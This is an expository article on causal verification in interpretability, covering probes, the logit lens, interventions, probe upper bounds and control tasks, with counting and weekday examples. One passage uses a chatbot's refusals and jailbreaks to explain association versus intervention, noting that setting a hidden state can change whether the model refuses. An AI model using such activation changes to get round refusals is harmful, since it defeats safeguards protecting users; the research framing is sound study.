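# Causal verification in interpretability: probe upper bounds, diagnostic interventions and deployable fixes

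## When a model holds an answer it does not give

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Causal verification tests an explanation of what a network does by changing something inside it. Researchers have repeatedly seen large language models answer a question wrongly even though the right answer could be worked out from the numbers inside the model at that moment. In a typical example from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a simple predictor trained on the numbers in a model's last layer picked the right candidate in 73.9% of the trials where the model had output the wrong one, about 37 times the chance rate.

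A figure like this sometimes means that the model has the answer and only needs help getting it out. Whether this is true in a given case depends on how information travels through the model.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and OpenAI's GPT-2, a small, old one, is enough to show how they work. An example prompt is "The nurse said that", which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses to study gender bias.

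Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries, and the vectors pass through 48 layers. After each layer, every token position has one vector, called a hidden state, which can be identified by its layer and position.

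Layers add to the hidden state and do not replace it. Each layer has two parts that do the adding. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "that" can take up something from "nurse". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps of layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

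h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Because each layer adds its output to the earlier ones, what layer 5 writes can still be present at layer 40, though a later layer can also cancel it or drown it out.

The output head follows the last layer and holds one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. For each token, it multiplies each entry of the final hidden state by the matching entry of the token's row and adds the products to get a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total of the exponentials. For "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues report a probability of 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he". With greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit; with other settings, it draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then adds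 the new token to the prompt and repeats the process.

When the model picks the next token, the output head uses only the final hidden state at the last position. The model can therefore represent an answer that has little or no effect on the output, either because the answer is at another position or because it lies along a direction in the final hidden state that barely changes the relevant logits.

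### Reading hidden states and changing them

One of two common ways to read a hidden state is with a probe, a small predictor trained on labelled examples while the model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016) brought the term into use with image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe takes a hidden state h and computes softmax(Wh + b), where training adjusts only W and b. To look for tense, for instance, a researcher records the hidden states of 1,000 sentences, trains a probe on 800 of them labelled past or present, and measures its accuracy on the other 200. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they take readings without influencing the model.

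The other is the logit lens, which needs no training. It applies the model's own output head to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the top-ranked tokens. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied it to GPT-2 on a sentence beginning "We train GPT-3, an aut". An early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". However, the post points out that a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then return nonsense. So if the right answer does not appear under the lens, that is weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it.

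An intervention, unlike either of these tools, deliberately changes a model's activations (the numbers its parts produce as it runs) or its weights to observe the effect on the output. Giulianelli and colleagues altered the hidden states of an older kind of language model in 2018, and the approach became common for transformers from about 2020. Vig and colleagues explained it with a medical analogy. A drug acts on a disease directly, but if it also causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the aspirin affects their health too, so researchers need to separate the two effects. In a language model, a single neuron can play the role of the aspirin. Changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. To find out how much of that increase passes through one neuron, the researchers keep the word "nurse", set the neuron to the value it takes for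 "man", and measure the ratio again.

### A gap with four possible explanations

In an invented example, researchers ask a model 1,000 questions of the form "Today is Tuesday. What day will it be in 45 days?" The model gets 20% right. A probe on its hidden states gets 95% right when tested on questions left out of the probe's training.

The probe therefore got right at least 750 of the 800 questions that the model got wrong. This count adds no information beyond the two percentages. If the probe's successes were independent of the model's failures, the expected count would be 0.95 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 760. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) made this comparison for seven models that miscount lists, and for every model the share of "probe right, model wrong" cases was within 0.02 of the product of the two rates. Something else has to explain the gap between the probe's accuracy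 and the model's, and there are at least four candidates.

The model may never use the information, since networks pick up a good deal that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these models still told past from present 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% for the same design trained on ordinary sentences of mixed tense and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the scores for tense fell to between 60% and 63%. Information can also be present in a form that the rest of the network cannot use. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the image file. The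 bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could identify the lion only from the photograph.

A model may also use the information wrongly, as when a late layer replaces a correct weekday with "Friday". *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes a similar case. Asked how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten, the small model Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8, although probes recover the count at every layer after the first embedding step. Under the logit lens, the leading number is 12 on entering layer 14 and after attention, then 8 after the MLP. Switching off that MLP changed the wrong answer, so it does contribute to the error. The probe evidence is weaker because it comes from 13 prompts that differ only in list length, and a probe could score well on them by detecting length.

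A third possibility is that the question was poorly formatted. The model may begin its reply with "Sure" or a date when the scoring rule accepts only a weekday as the first word. When Venkatesh separated the ten apples with commas instead of spaces, two of the three failing models went from 0% to 100%. Those percentages come from one list, repeated with identical results, so they do not measure how well the models count in general. But the commas do not contain the answer, so a model that succeeds with them already had some way of getting to ten.

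Finally, the probe may have learned to do the task itself. The hidden states surely contain "Tuesday" and "45", and a flexible enough probe could learn to do the calendar arithmetic from those two, in which case the 95% would measure the probe's ability rather than the model's. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested for this problem in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. Their probes recovered the first digit of a three-digit sum with over 90% accuracy, whether or not the model had added correctly. At layer 5, other probes could read the digits of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes for the sum were doing the addition, they should have worked there too, but they worked only in deeper layers. Sun and colleagues still think the probe is more likely to be sharpening partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode fully than reading a clean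 copy of the right sum.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they call for different responses. Rewording the prompt takes almost no effort. If the probe did the arithmetic, the model may not contain an answer to recover.

### What it means to call something a bottleneck

People who find such a gap often say that the model has a bottleneck, meaning a step where information the model holds stops reaching the output, so that fixing that step restores performance. This is a causal claim. If layer 30 is the bottleneck for weekdays, then some change to layer 30 alone should restore performance on weekdays. Probing cannot confirm that prediction, because a probe reads hidden states without changing the model.

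This holds even when the probe reads the same hidden state as the output head. *RepProbe* (2026) studied models that count repeated actions in video clips. A linear probe trained on that state recovered the count far more accurately than the models' answers did, while one model's answers settled on "fifteen". The count evidently survives to the last layer, which narrows the search considerably. This does not yet show that fixing the output head would produce correct answers, because the probe only had to distinguish 20 counts, whereas the head has to handle every word the model might output.

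### Three kinds of result

Suppose the researchers with the weekday model suspect that an MLP in layer 30 overwrites the answer. When they switch it off, the model can no longer write normal sentences, so they restrict its output to the seven weekday names, and it scores 90%. With the same restriction and the MLP left on, it scores 22%, so the restriction alone does not explain the rise. Later they retrain a small part of the weights. With no restriction on its output, the retrained model gets 45% right and does as well as before on everything else they test.

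They now have three success rates for one model.

| Kind of result | Question it settles | Help allowed | Weekday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe upper bound | How well can a predictor of this form recover the answer from this hidden state? | Answer labels to train the probe; the model stays untouched | 95% |
| Diagnostic intervention | Does changing the suspected step restore the answer? | Whatever isolates the step, including answer labels or restricted outputs, if the researchers declare it | 90% |
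| Deployable fix | Does the model do better in ordinary use? | Labelled examples in training, but no answer labels or restricted outputs in use, and an acceptable cost to other abilities | 45% |

The 95% describes what a probe can extract from the model, not how often the model answers correctly, and a calendar app built on the model would give users the right day one time in five. The intervention that reaches 90% is not a usable repair, because it leaves the model unable to write a sentence. The 45% reached by retraining does not mean that the model lacks the answer to the other 55% of questions, since the retraining may have been too weak. Even if retraining had reached 97%, that would not contradict the probe. A probe upper bound estimates what a predictor of the same form could extract at that one site, while retraining can build a computation that was not there before.

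A probe can be part of a fix, but the whole system then needs to be tested separately. Sun and colleagues' probes were over 80% accurate at spotting wrong steps in worked arithmetic problems. When the team used them to decide which steps the model should redo, this corrected at most 11% of the wrong steps.

Published work shows the same gap between diagnosing a weakness and having a usable fix. In *Diagnosis is not a policy* (2026), the most effective form of oracle help, which depends on knowing the right answer, raised scores by 43, 42 and 18 percentage points in three comparisons, while practical actions aimed at the same weakness changed them by 5, −2 and 2 points. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) found that, in a system built from several language-model modules, the module diagnosed as the bottleneck was the worst place to apply a patch. Some authors now label their results to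 reflect this difference. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, a study of counting, Garcia (2026) describes one repair as a "diagnostic instrument" and another as the deployable fix.

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have faced more pressure to produce fixes. That year's International Conference on Machine Learning included a workshop on actionable interpretability, and for 21.8% of the papers submitted, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) drew on the workshop's discussions to propose a checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They defend exploratory work and do not want every study to end in a product, but when a study offers a remedy, they want it to beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning without damaging unrelated abilities. For the weekday model, the first result to compare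 with the 45% would come from a prompt that tells the model to count off the weeks before answering.

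## Stating the bottleneck claim so that it can fail

"The weekday model has a bottleneck" is hard to refute. If switching off one layer changes nothing, the researchers can try another, and if doing so restores a quarter of the correct answers, they can call the bottleneck partial. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about a model's fault needs a stable part to act on, a predictable effect of acting on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current explanations don't meet these requirements. For the weekday model, a claim that does might read: "At the last token position, the MLP in layer 30 replaces the right day with a wrong one. Without that MLP's output, the model will pick the right day out of seven for at least 60% of new questions."

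Researchers should write down the bottleneck claim, along with the other explanations that fit the same facts, before they change anything in the model. So far, the only facts are that a probe gets 95% and the model gets 20%.

### Six places where the answer can go missing

The table uses the earlier question about the day 45 days after a Tuesday, which is a Friday.

| Where the failure lies | In the weekday model | Observation that points to it |
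|---|---|---|
| The model never computes the answer | It holds "Tuesday" and "45" but does not combine them | Probes read both inputs but fail on the answer at every layer and position |
| It computes the answer at one position and does not move it | "Friday" is present at "45" but not at the last token | Probes read the answer at the earlier position and fail at the last one |
| A later layer overwrites it | Layer 30 turns "Friday" into "Monday" | Under the logit lens, the right answer leads before the layer and trails after it; removing what the layer adds brings it back |
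| The output head does not read it | The final hidden state separates the seven days, but their logits do not follow | A probe succeeds on the final hidden state, no layer's lens favours the answer, and retraining only the weekday rows restores it |
| Other tokens outscore it | "Friday" beats the other days but loses to "Sure" | The right answer ranks first among the possible answers but not in the whole vocabulary |
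| The scoring rule misses it | The model replies "That would be a Friday" | A person finds the right answer in replies marked wrong |

The scoring rule and the competing tokens are worth checking first, because this takes only the model's replies and logits. Garcia tripled the length of the digit tokens' rows in the output head of Qwen3-8B without changing their directions. Counting accuracy over the whole vocabulary rose from 0% to 26.5%, about the same as when the model could choose only among nine digits. Competing tokens therefore explained the difference between whole-vocabulary and digits-only accuracy, but nearly three quarters of the answers were still wrong. When Garcia instead pushed the digit read by a probe into the model's free replies, 83.5% of the remaining errors were replies that did not begin with a digit.

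One model can also fail in different places on different questions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of made-up answers, raising the right answer's score to a set level corrected most failures in most models, but in others the wrong answer still scored higher. An earlier version of the study sorted whole models into types based on a distorted readout. The later version tests each item instead.

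Showing that a model never computed something is harder, because a probe can miss a value that the model did compute. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examines a claim that models work out intermediate values only while writing out their reasoning. The original probe read the value 50.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 95% to 100% of the time within it. A successful probe can also mislead. When the model answers directly, the final answer determines the intermediate value within each family of matched problems, so a probe just before the answer may be reading the intermediate value from the final answer.

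The same failure can also fit two rows of the table. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answers were evenly split among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and most models scored close to that. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes read the count with over 80% accuracy at the word's last token but below 80% at the prompt's last token, which suggests that some information is lost between the two positions. Datta and colleagues call this loss moderate, and a moderate loss would not reduce a model's accuracy to the level of guessing.

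They put more weight on overwriting. Under the logit lens, the final layer's attention and MLP moved about 9% and 8% of the probability away from the right answer in that model. But they measured this on questions the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must end up ahead, so a shift towards it was guaranteed at some point. The result is informative because the shift came so late.

### Counting repeated words

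Venkatesh, whose ten-apples prompt appeared earlier, makes the most specific overwriting claim. Venkatesh trained probes on each of five models to predict the length of lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. It scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Model | Answer for ten words | Layer where the wrong answer settles | Depth | Probe R² there |
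|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 14 | 87.5% | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 26 | 92.8% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 24 | 85.7% | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | none | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | none | – | – |

Venkatesh concludes that in Llama-3.2-1B, where R² is above 0.99 from the first layer on, a late MLP overwrites the count when the model is given a list of repeated words. This doesn't seem to happen with lists of digits. The model answered 8 when "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X" was repeated ten times, but 10 when the repeated item was "1" or "0". However, it incorrectly answered 9 for "7", and Venkatesh ran this comparison on only one model.

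Neither prediction in the table's overwriting row holds for Llama-3.2-1B. The first is that the correct count should lead before layer 14, but the "12" seen there earlier for ten apples appears for every list of 8 to 15 words. The second is that removing the MLP's output should restore the correct count. Removing it left the answer at 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and changed it to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words. For eight words, where 8 was correct, the answer changed to 7.

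Llama-3.2-3B does somewhat better. The lens shows "10" before layer 26 and "14" after it, though it also shows "10" before the layer when the list has 11 or 12 words. Setting the MLP's output to zero moved the logits towards the right answer at all six lengths tested, but the model gave that answer only for eight words. Replacing the output with its average from lists of distinct words gave right answers for 8, 9 and 11 words. Some of these right answers may come from the replacement itself, because the unmodified model answers 11 for ten distinct words.

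The late MLPs contribute to the errors, but it is much less certain that they block a finished count from reaching the output. This is especially uncertain in the smaller Llama, where probes can still decode the count after layer 14. That layer has therefore not erased the count, and the probe results are equally consistent with an output head that does not use it.

### A model that answers about the wrong object

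*Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (Ootani, 2026) studies models with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters, small enough to test on every possible input. Each scene contains one object on the left and one on the right, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, giving 256 possible scenes. Training covers three kinds of question and leaves out "shape of right". To answer that question, a model must bind the shape to the correct object by combining "shape" and "right", which it has seen only in separate questions.

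None of the models learned to do this. In the two versions that receive the scene as a plain code for each colour and shape, accuracy was 18% and 22%, where guessing gives 25%. A probe on the last token's hidden state read the right-hand shape with 95% accuracy. Ootani then changed the shapes in the scene to see whether the answer would change to match. The answer matched the new shape 18% and 22% of the time when the right-hand shape changed, no better than chance, and 71% and 86% of the time when the left-hand shape changed. As a check, Ootani made the same changes for "shape of left", a question from training, and the answer matched the left-hand shape every time.

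So the output depends on the wrong object while the right answer stays decodable. None of the six rows describes this well, since the model is in effect answering a different question, and a list of rival explanations should leave room for such cases. The probe's 95% also may not reflect anything the model worked out. These models add the code for the whole scene to the vector at every token position, so the right-hand shape is present at the last token before any layer has run.

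A third version reads the scene as a text description. It scored 24%, much like the others, but the probe got only 28% on it, so its fault was different from theirs.

### Three levels of causal question

Ootani answered different questions by probing the hidden state and by changing the scene. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such questions into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The levels are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B in this particular case?).

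They illustrate the levels with a chatbot that refuses some requests. At the level of association, researchers collect prompts, note whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), and test whether a hidden state h helps to predict it:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe accurately predicts refusal from a layer's activations h, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might represent something, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both h and the decision to refuse. Changing h would then have no effect on refusal, however accurate the probe.

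At the level of intervention, researchers set h to a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the model run, and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). The "do" marks a value the researchers imposed rather than observed. A difference shows that changing h changes refusal on the prompts tested, but h may not be the only route to refusal, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

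The counterfactual question is what change to h would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked. An intervention's average effect cannot answer it. Suppose an intervention raises refusals from 40 to 60 in 100 prompts. It may have turned 20 compliant replies into refusals, or it may have turned 50 compliant replies into refusals and 30 refusals into compliant replies. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the effects on individual prompts differ.

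Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about verifying the effect of one exact change to h when they call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the outcome when a variable is changed and all random noise is held the same. A language model with greedy decoding has no such noise, so researchers can rerun the jailbreak with the new h and observe the result. Verification becomes difficult again when the question is about a concept, as in "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" Many different changes to h could represent that recognition, and they may not give the same answer.

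To keep the levels separate, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. One estimand for the weekday model is the accuracy of the best linear probe on layer 30. Another is the change in the model's accuracy when researchers remove that layer's MLP output. Measuring the first on a million questions instead of a thousand would not help estimate the second.

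Joshi and colleagues also checked how often papers blur these levels. An AI model, with some human checking, labelled 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowered the figure to 47%. The result depends a good deal on the reading of certain verbs. For example, the labelling rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the paper's own checklist for researchers treats it as a claim of association.

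### What to fix in advance

Before intervening, the weekday researchers could commit themselves to the following plan:

- **Site:** the output of the layer 30 MLP at the last token position.
- **Endpoint:** the percentage of questions answered correctly, from a single run on the whole test set.
- **Evaluation protocol:** the highest logit among the seven weekday names, with and without the intervention.
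- **Data splits:** no combination of starting day and number of days appears in both the training and the test questions.
- **Refuting result:** accuracy below 60%, or an equal gain from the same change to another layer's MLP.

The site must specify a token position as well as a layer. When Garcia applied the logit lens to hidden states averaged over the words to be counted, the right number ranked first at most 23% of the time. At the last token, which the model answers from, it ranked first up to 42% of the time. The evaluation protocol matters as much, because switching protocols halfway can produce an apparent gain. The same unmodified model scored 13.7% when choosing among nine digits, 0% when choosing among all tokens and 7.2% when writing freely.

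Ootani's paper shows how a loosely defined endpoint can lead to an unsupported claim. Its first version reported that the text-reading models briefly scored above chance on the untrained question, peaking at 35.8%. That figure averaged each training run's highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores will be high even when there is no effect. When all runs were averaged at the same point in training, the peak was 27.2%, which is not distinguishable from chance, and Ootani withdrew the claim.

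Datta and colleagues put each word in only one of the training, development and test sets. Otherwise, a probe could have learned in training that "distribution" contains three i's and then recognised the word during evaluation.

Setting a threshold beforehand mainly guards against researchers' own bias. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and can't be quietly replaced with a weaker one. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, makes this checkable by putting its metrics, thresholds and predicted directions in a public, dated record before the data existed, or at least before anyone had read them. It lists failed predictions beside successful ones.

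That record has a third category, for predictions that could not be scored because the test itself had not worked. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* ran into this problem with a swap test meant to show whether the written reasoning depended on an intermediate value. The threshold was an effect of 0.05, and the results were 0.00 and 0.03, which seemed to show clearly that it did not. But the test later failed its positive control, a case where it should have found an effect, so the results cannot show whether the reasoning depended on the value.

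## Measuring what a probe can read, and what its score bounds

The probe on the weekday model got 95% right. A probe's score gives a minimum for how much information about the answer is in the hidden state. It estimates a maximum only for a part of the model that reads the same hidden state in the same way as the probe, so the common term "upper bound" is correct only for that comparison. The score does not limit what a repaired model could do.

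### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a probe reads a count between 1 and 9 from the hidden state at one layer and one token position. It assigns a probability to each of the nine counts. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q over the prompts, where q is the probability the probe gave to the right count. The loss on a prompt is 0 bits if q is 1, 1 bit if q is 1/2, and 3 bits if q is 1/8.

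The test must use new prompts, because a probe can memorise the ones it trained on. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, so with only 1,000 training prompts a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. When prompts are scarce, researchers divide them into about five groups, called folds. They train a probe on all but one fold, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat this until every fold has been used for testing.

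### A minimum for the information present

Nine equally likely counts carry log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of uncertainty before anyone looks at the hidden state. This is the entropy H(Y), where Y is the count. An ideal reader who sees the hidden state R may still be left with some uncertainty, written H(Y|R). The mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

Nobody can compute H(Y|R) directly for a real model, because that would take the true probability of every count given every possible hidden state. The probe's cross-entropy can stand in for it, because it can only be too high:

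cross-entropy = H(Y|R) + D

D is the average mismatch between the true probabilities and the probe's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise, which gives a lower bound:

I(R;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

If the probe's cross-entropy on new prompts is 0.40 bits, the hidden state holds at least 3.17 − 0.40 = 2.77 bits of information about the count, give or take sampling error. A better probe might show that it holds more.

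*Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) shows that accuracy is only a rough guide to this quantity. For example, suppose two hypothetical probes are both right 90% of the time. The first gives the correct count a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Its cross-entropy is 0.19 bits, so at least 2.98 bits are present. The second gives the correct count probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 in the same cases. Its cross-entropy is 1.56 bits, which establishes only that at least 1.61 bits are present.

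A low score, however, is weak evidence that information is missing. Suppose a hidden state records whether the first half of a list holds an odd number of apples and whether the second half does, and all four combinations are equally common. The total is odd when exactly one half is odd, a rule called exclusive-or. The two facts fully determine whether the total is odd, so the hidden state holds 1 bit about the answer. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two facts. More weight on "first half odd" helps when the second half is even and hurts just as much when it is odd, and the same goes for the other fact. Training therefore leaves both weights at zero, and the probe gives "odd" and "even" a probability of one half each, which is 0 bits. A probe with a small hidden layer would get every case right.

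Mutual information is also a poor measure of what the model has worked out. The words of a list already determine its length, so the prompt holds the full 3.17 bits before the model processes it, and no later layer can add to them. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the comparison with an encrypted document, which has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version does, because mutual information includes whatever a reader could recover with unlimited computation, even by breaking the encryption.

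In a speech model with 24 layers, Choi and colleagues found that a linear probe's estimate of the information about spoken words peaked in a middle layer, although the true amount can only stay level or fall with depth. The early layers had made the information easier for a linear probe to read, without adding any. When the researchers retrained all the remaining layers as one large probe, the estimate was always higher than the linear probe's.

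### A maximum for what one component can use

For a claim about a bottleneck, researchers need to know how much a particular kind of reader can get out of a hidden state. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced V-information to measure this. V stands for the set of readers allowed, such as all linear probes, and the definition replaces the ideal reader with the best one in that set:

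H_V(Y|R) = the lowest cross-entropy that any reader in V can reach

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers given no hidden state. If V contains every possible reader, V-information equals mutual information. In the odd-and-even example, V-information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes with a suitable hidden layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden state that encodes a label in a very nonlinear form has high mutual information but low usable information. V-information can also rise from one layer to the next, because a layer can perform computations that the readers in V cannot.

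*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) argues for choosing V to match the component being studied: a probe meant to show how much a component could extract should have exactly the same architecture as that component. The component's own weights are then among the settings the probe could learn, so the component cannot extract more than the probe does at its best setting. The V-information is therefore an upper bound on what the component uses.

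Pimentel and colleagues applied this to attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention. For each word, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the words available to it. A syntax tree links each word to the one it depends on, as "the" depends on "nurse". The researchers scored each tree by multiplying the attention weights along its links, then divided that score by the sum of the scores for all possible trees to get a probability. For their probe, they trained a new head of the same form and size to give the correct tree a high probability.

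An English sentence in the data carries about 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT, an early transformer, and 82% and 89% from the similar models RoBERTa and ALBERT. It extracted far less from an untrained copy of BERT's design. A version of the probe that forced two of the head's weight matrices to be equal, as some earlier probes had in effect done, reached only 23 bits. A probe that is more restricted than the component can therefore underestimate the maximum the component could extract.

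The researchers also ran the same calculation on the attention weights of BERT's heads. None of the heads closely resembled a syntax tree. Several heads may share the work, but the 28.0 bits are not evidence that they do. The bound can be very loose, and Pimentel and colleagues do not establish how loose it is.

Grammatical number is a clearer case of a probe using an encoding that the model does not. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to tell singular from plural in BERT. A single probe for both nouns and verbs removed nearly all the uncertainty about number. But when they deleted the number information and checked which verb forms BERT predicted, they found that BERT relies on separate encodings for nouns and verbs. They call an encoding functional if the model depends on it and spurious if only the probe does. A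 property must be extractable for a model to use it, but extracting it with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

The output head is the easiest component of a language model to match with a probe, because it is already a linear map. If a model may answer only with the digits 1 to 9, the nine digit rows of its output head amount to a linear probe with fixed weights, so a linear probe on the final hidden state at the last position has the same form. *RepProbe* used this design to study counting in videos. On its real clips, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were off by 7.88 repetitions on average, and the probe was off by 3.05. On synthetic clips with a single flashing or moving shape, the errors were 7.77 and 0.59. The output head could have done much better with different weights in its number rows.

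The same reasoning fails for a linear probe on a middle layer. The attention and MLPs in the layers above it can extract information that no linear probe can, so the probe's score is not an upper bound on what the rest of the model uses.

### What a repair can gain, and why it usually gains less

A repair can score higher than the probe by using a richer reader on the same hidden state, as in the odd-and-even example, or by changing an earlier part of the model so that the hidden state holds the answer in a more readable form. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with information theory, because such processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. In Garcia's counting study, retraining part of the attention gave 83.1% correct free replies, above the study's "diagnostic upper bound" of 72.4%.

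When a model reasons in writing, each new token adds hidden states that did not exist when the probe was applied. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared direct answers with written reasoning on 25 tasks. Written reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 46% to 69%, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 9% to 85%, though it made the model worse on two tasks. Researchers cannot use a probe at the end of the prompt to determine how much a model will gain from 200 more tokens of reasoning.

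The score only estimates the maximum, even for readers with the same form as the probe. Training on limited data rarely finds the best possible weights, so the estimate tends to be low. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their probe, so the true maximum for a BERT attention head may be above 28.0 bits.

In practice, though, most repairs do worse than the probe, which has several advantages that a model in use does not:

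- **Labels.** The probe trained on right answers for exactly this task, and the model may have seen few examples of it.
- **A known set of answers.** Like the *RepProbe* probe with its 20 counts, a probe never has to consider other tokens or keep writing.
- **A chosen site.** Researchers try many layers and report one that works well, while the output head always reads the last.
- **Familiar data.** Test questions usually look like the training questions. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, the probes had learned from lists of 3 to 15 items and failed on lengths outside that range.

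None of this stops a probe from being useful by itself, for example as a monitor that flags likely errors.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising each word's usual part-of-speech tag, such as noun or verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes the best-known check for this. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict these tags from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

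| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly everything, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% score. Dropout, the most common way to constrain a probe, did not fix this, but a much smaller hidden layer helped.

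A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still presents selectivity as the way to put probe accuracy in context, but the measure has had critics from the start. A control task gives each word a single tag, whereas in real part-of-speech tagging a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity contradicted other evidence. Its method of probing a model through prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Using selectivity this way assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but hidden states that make words easy to identify also contribute.

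*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send both the probe and the labels. If a probe memorises the tag for each word, the message must include that list, which makes it longer. The measure therefore penalises memorisation without a separate random task, and the paper reports that it needs less tuning of the probe.

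For the weekday model, a control task could assign a random day to each combination of starting day and number of days. If no combination appears in both the training and test sets, the probe cannot rely on memorised labels, and its control score will be near the guessing rate of one in seven. But a probe that had learned to do the calendar arithmetic itself would still show high selectivity, because arithmetic follows a rule and random labels do not. High selectivity therefore rules out memorisation but doesn't show whether the model or the probe computed the day.

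### Other controls

Researchers address that gap by comparing the probe with a baseline. They train one probe on the hidden state and another on a simpler input, such as the vectors for "Tuesday" and "45" before any layer has run. If the second probe does as well as the first, the layers have added nothing that this kind of probe can detect.

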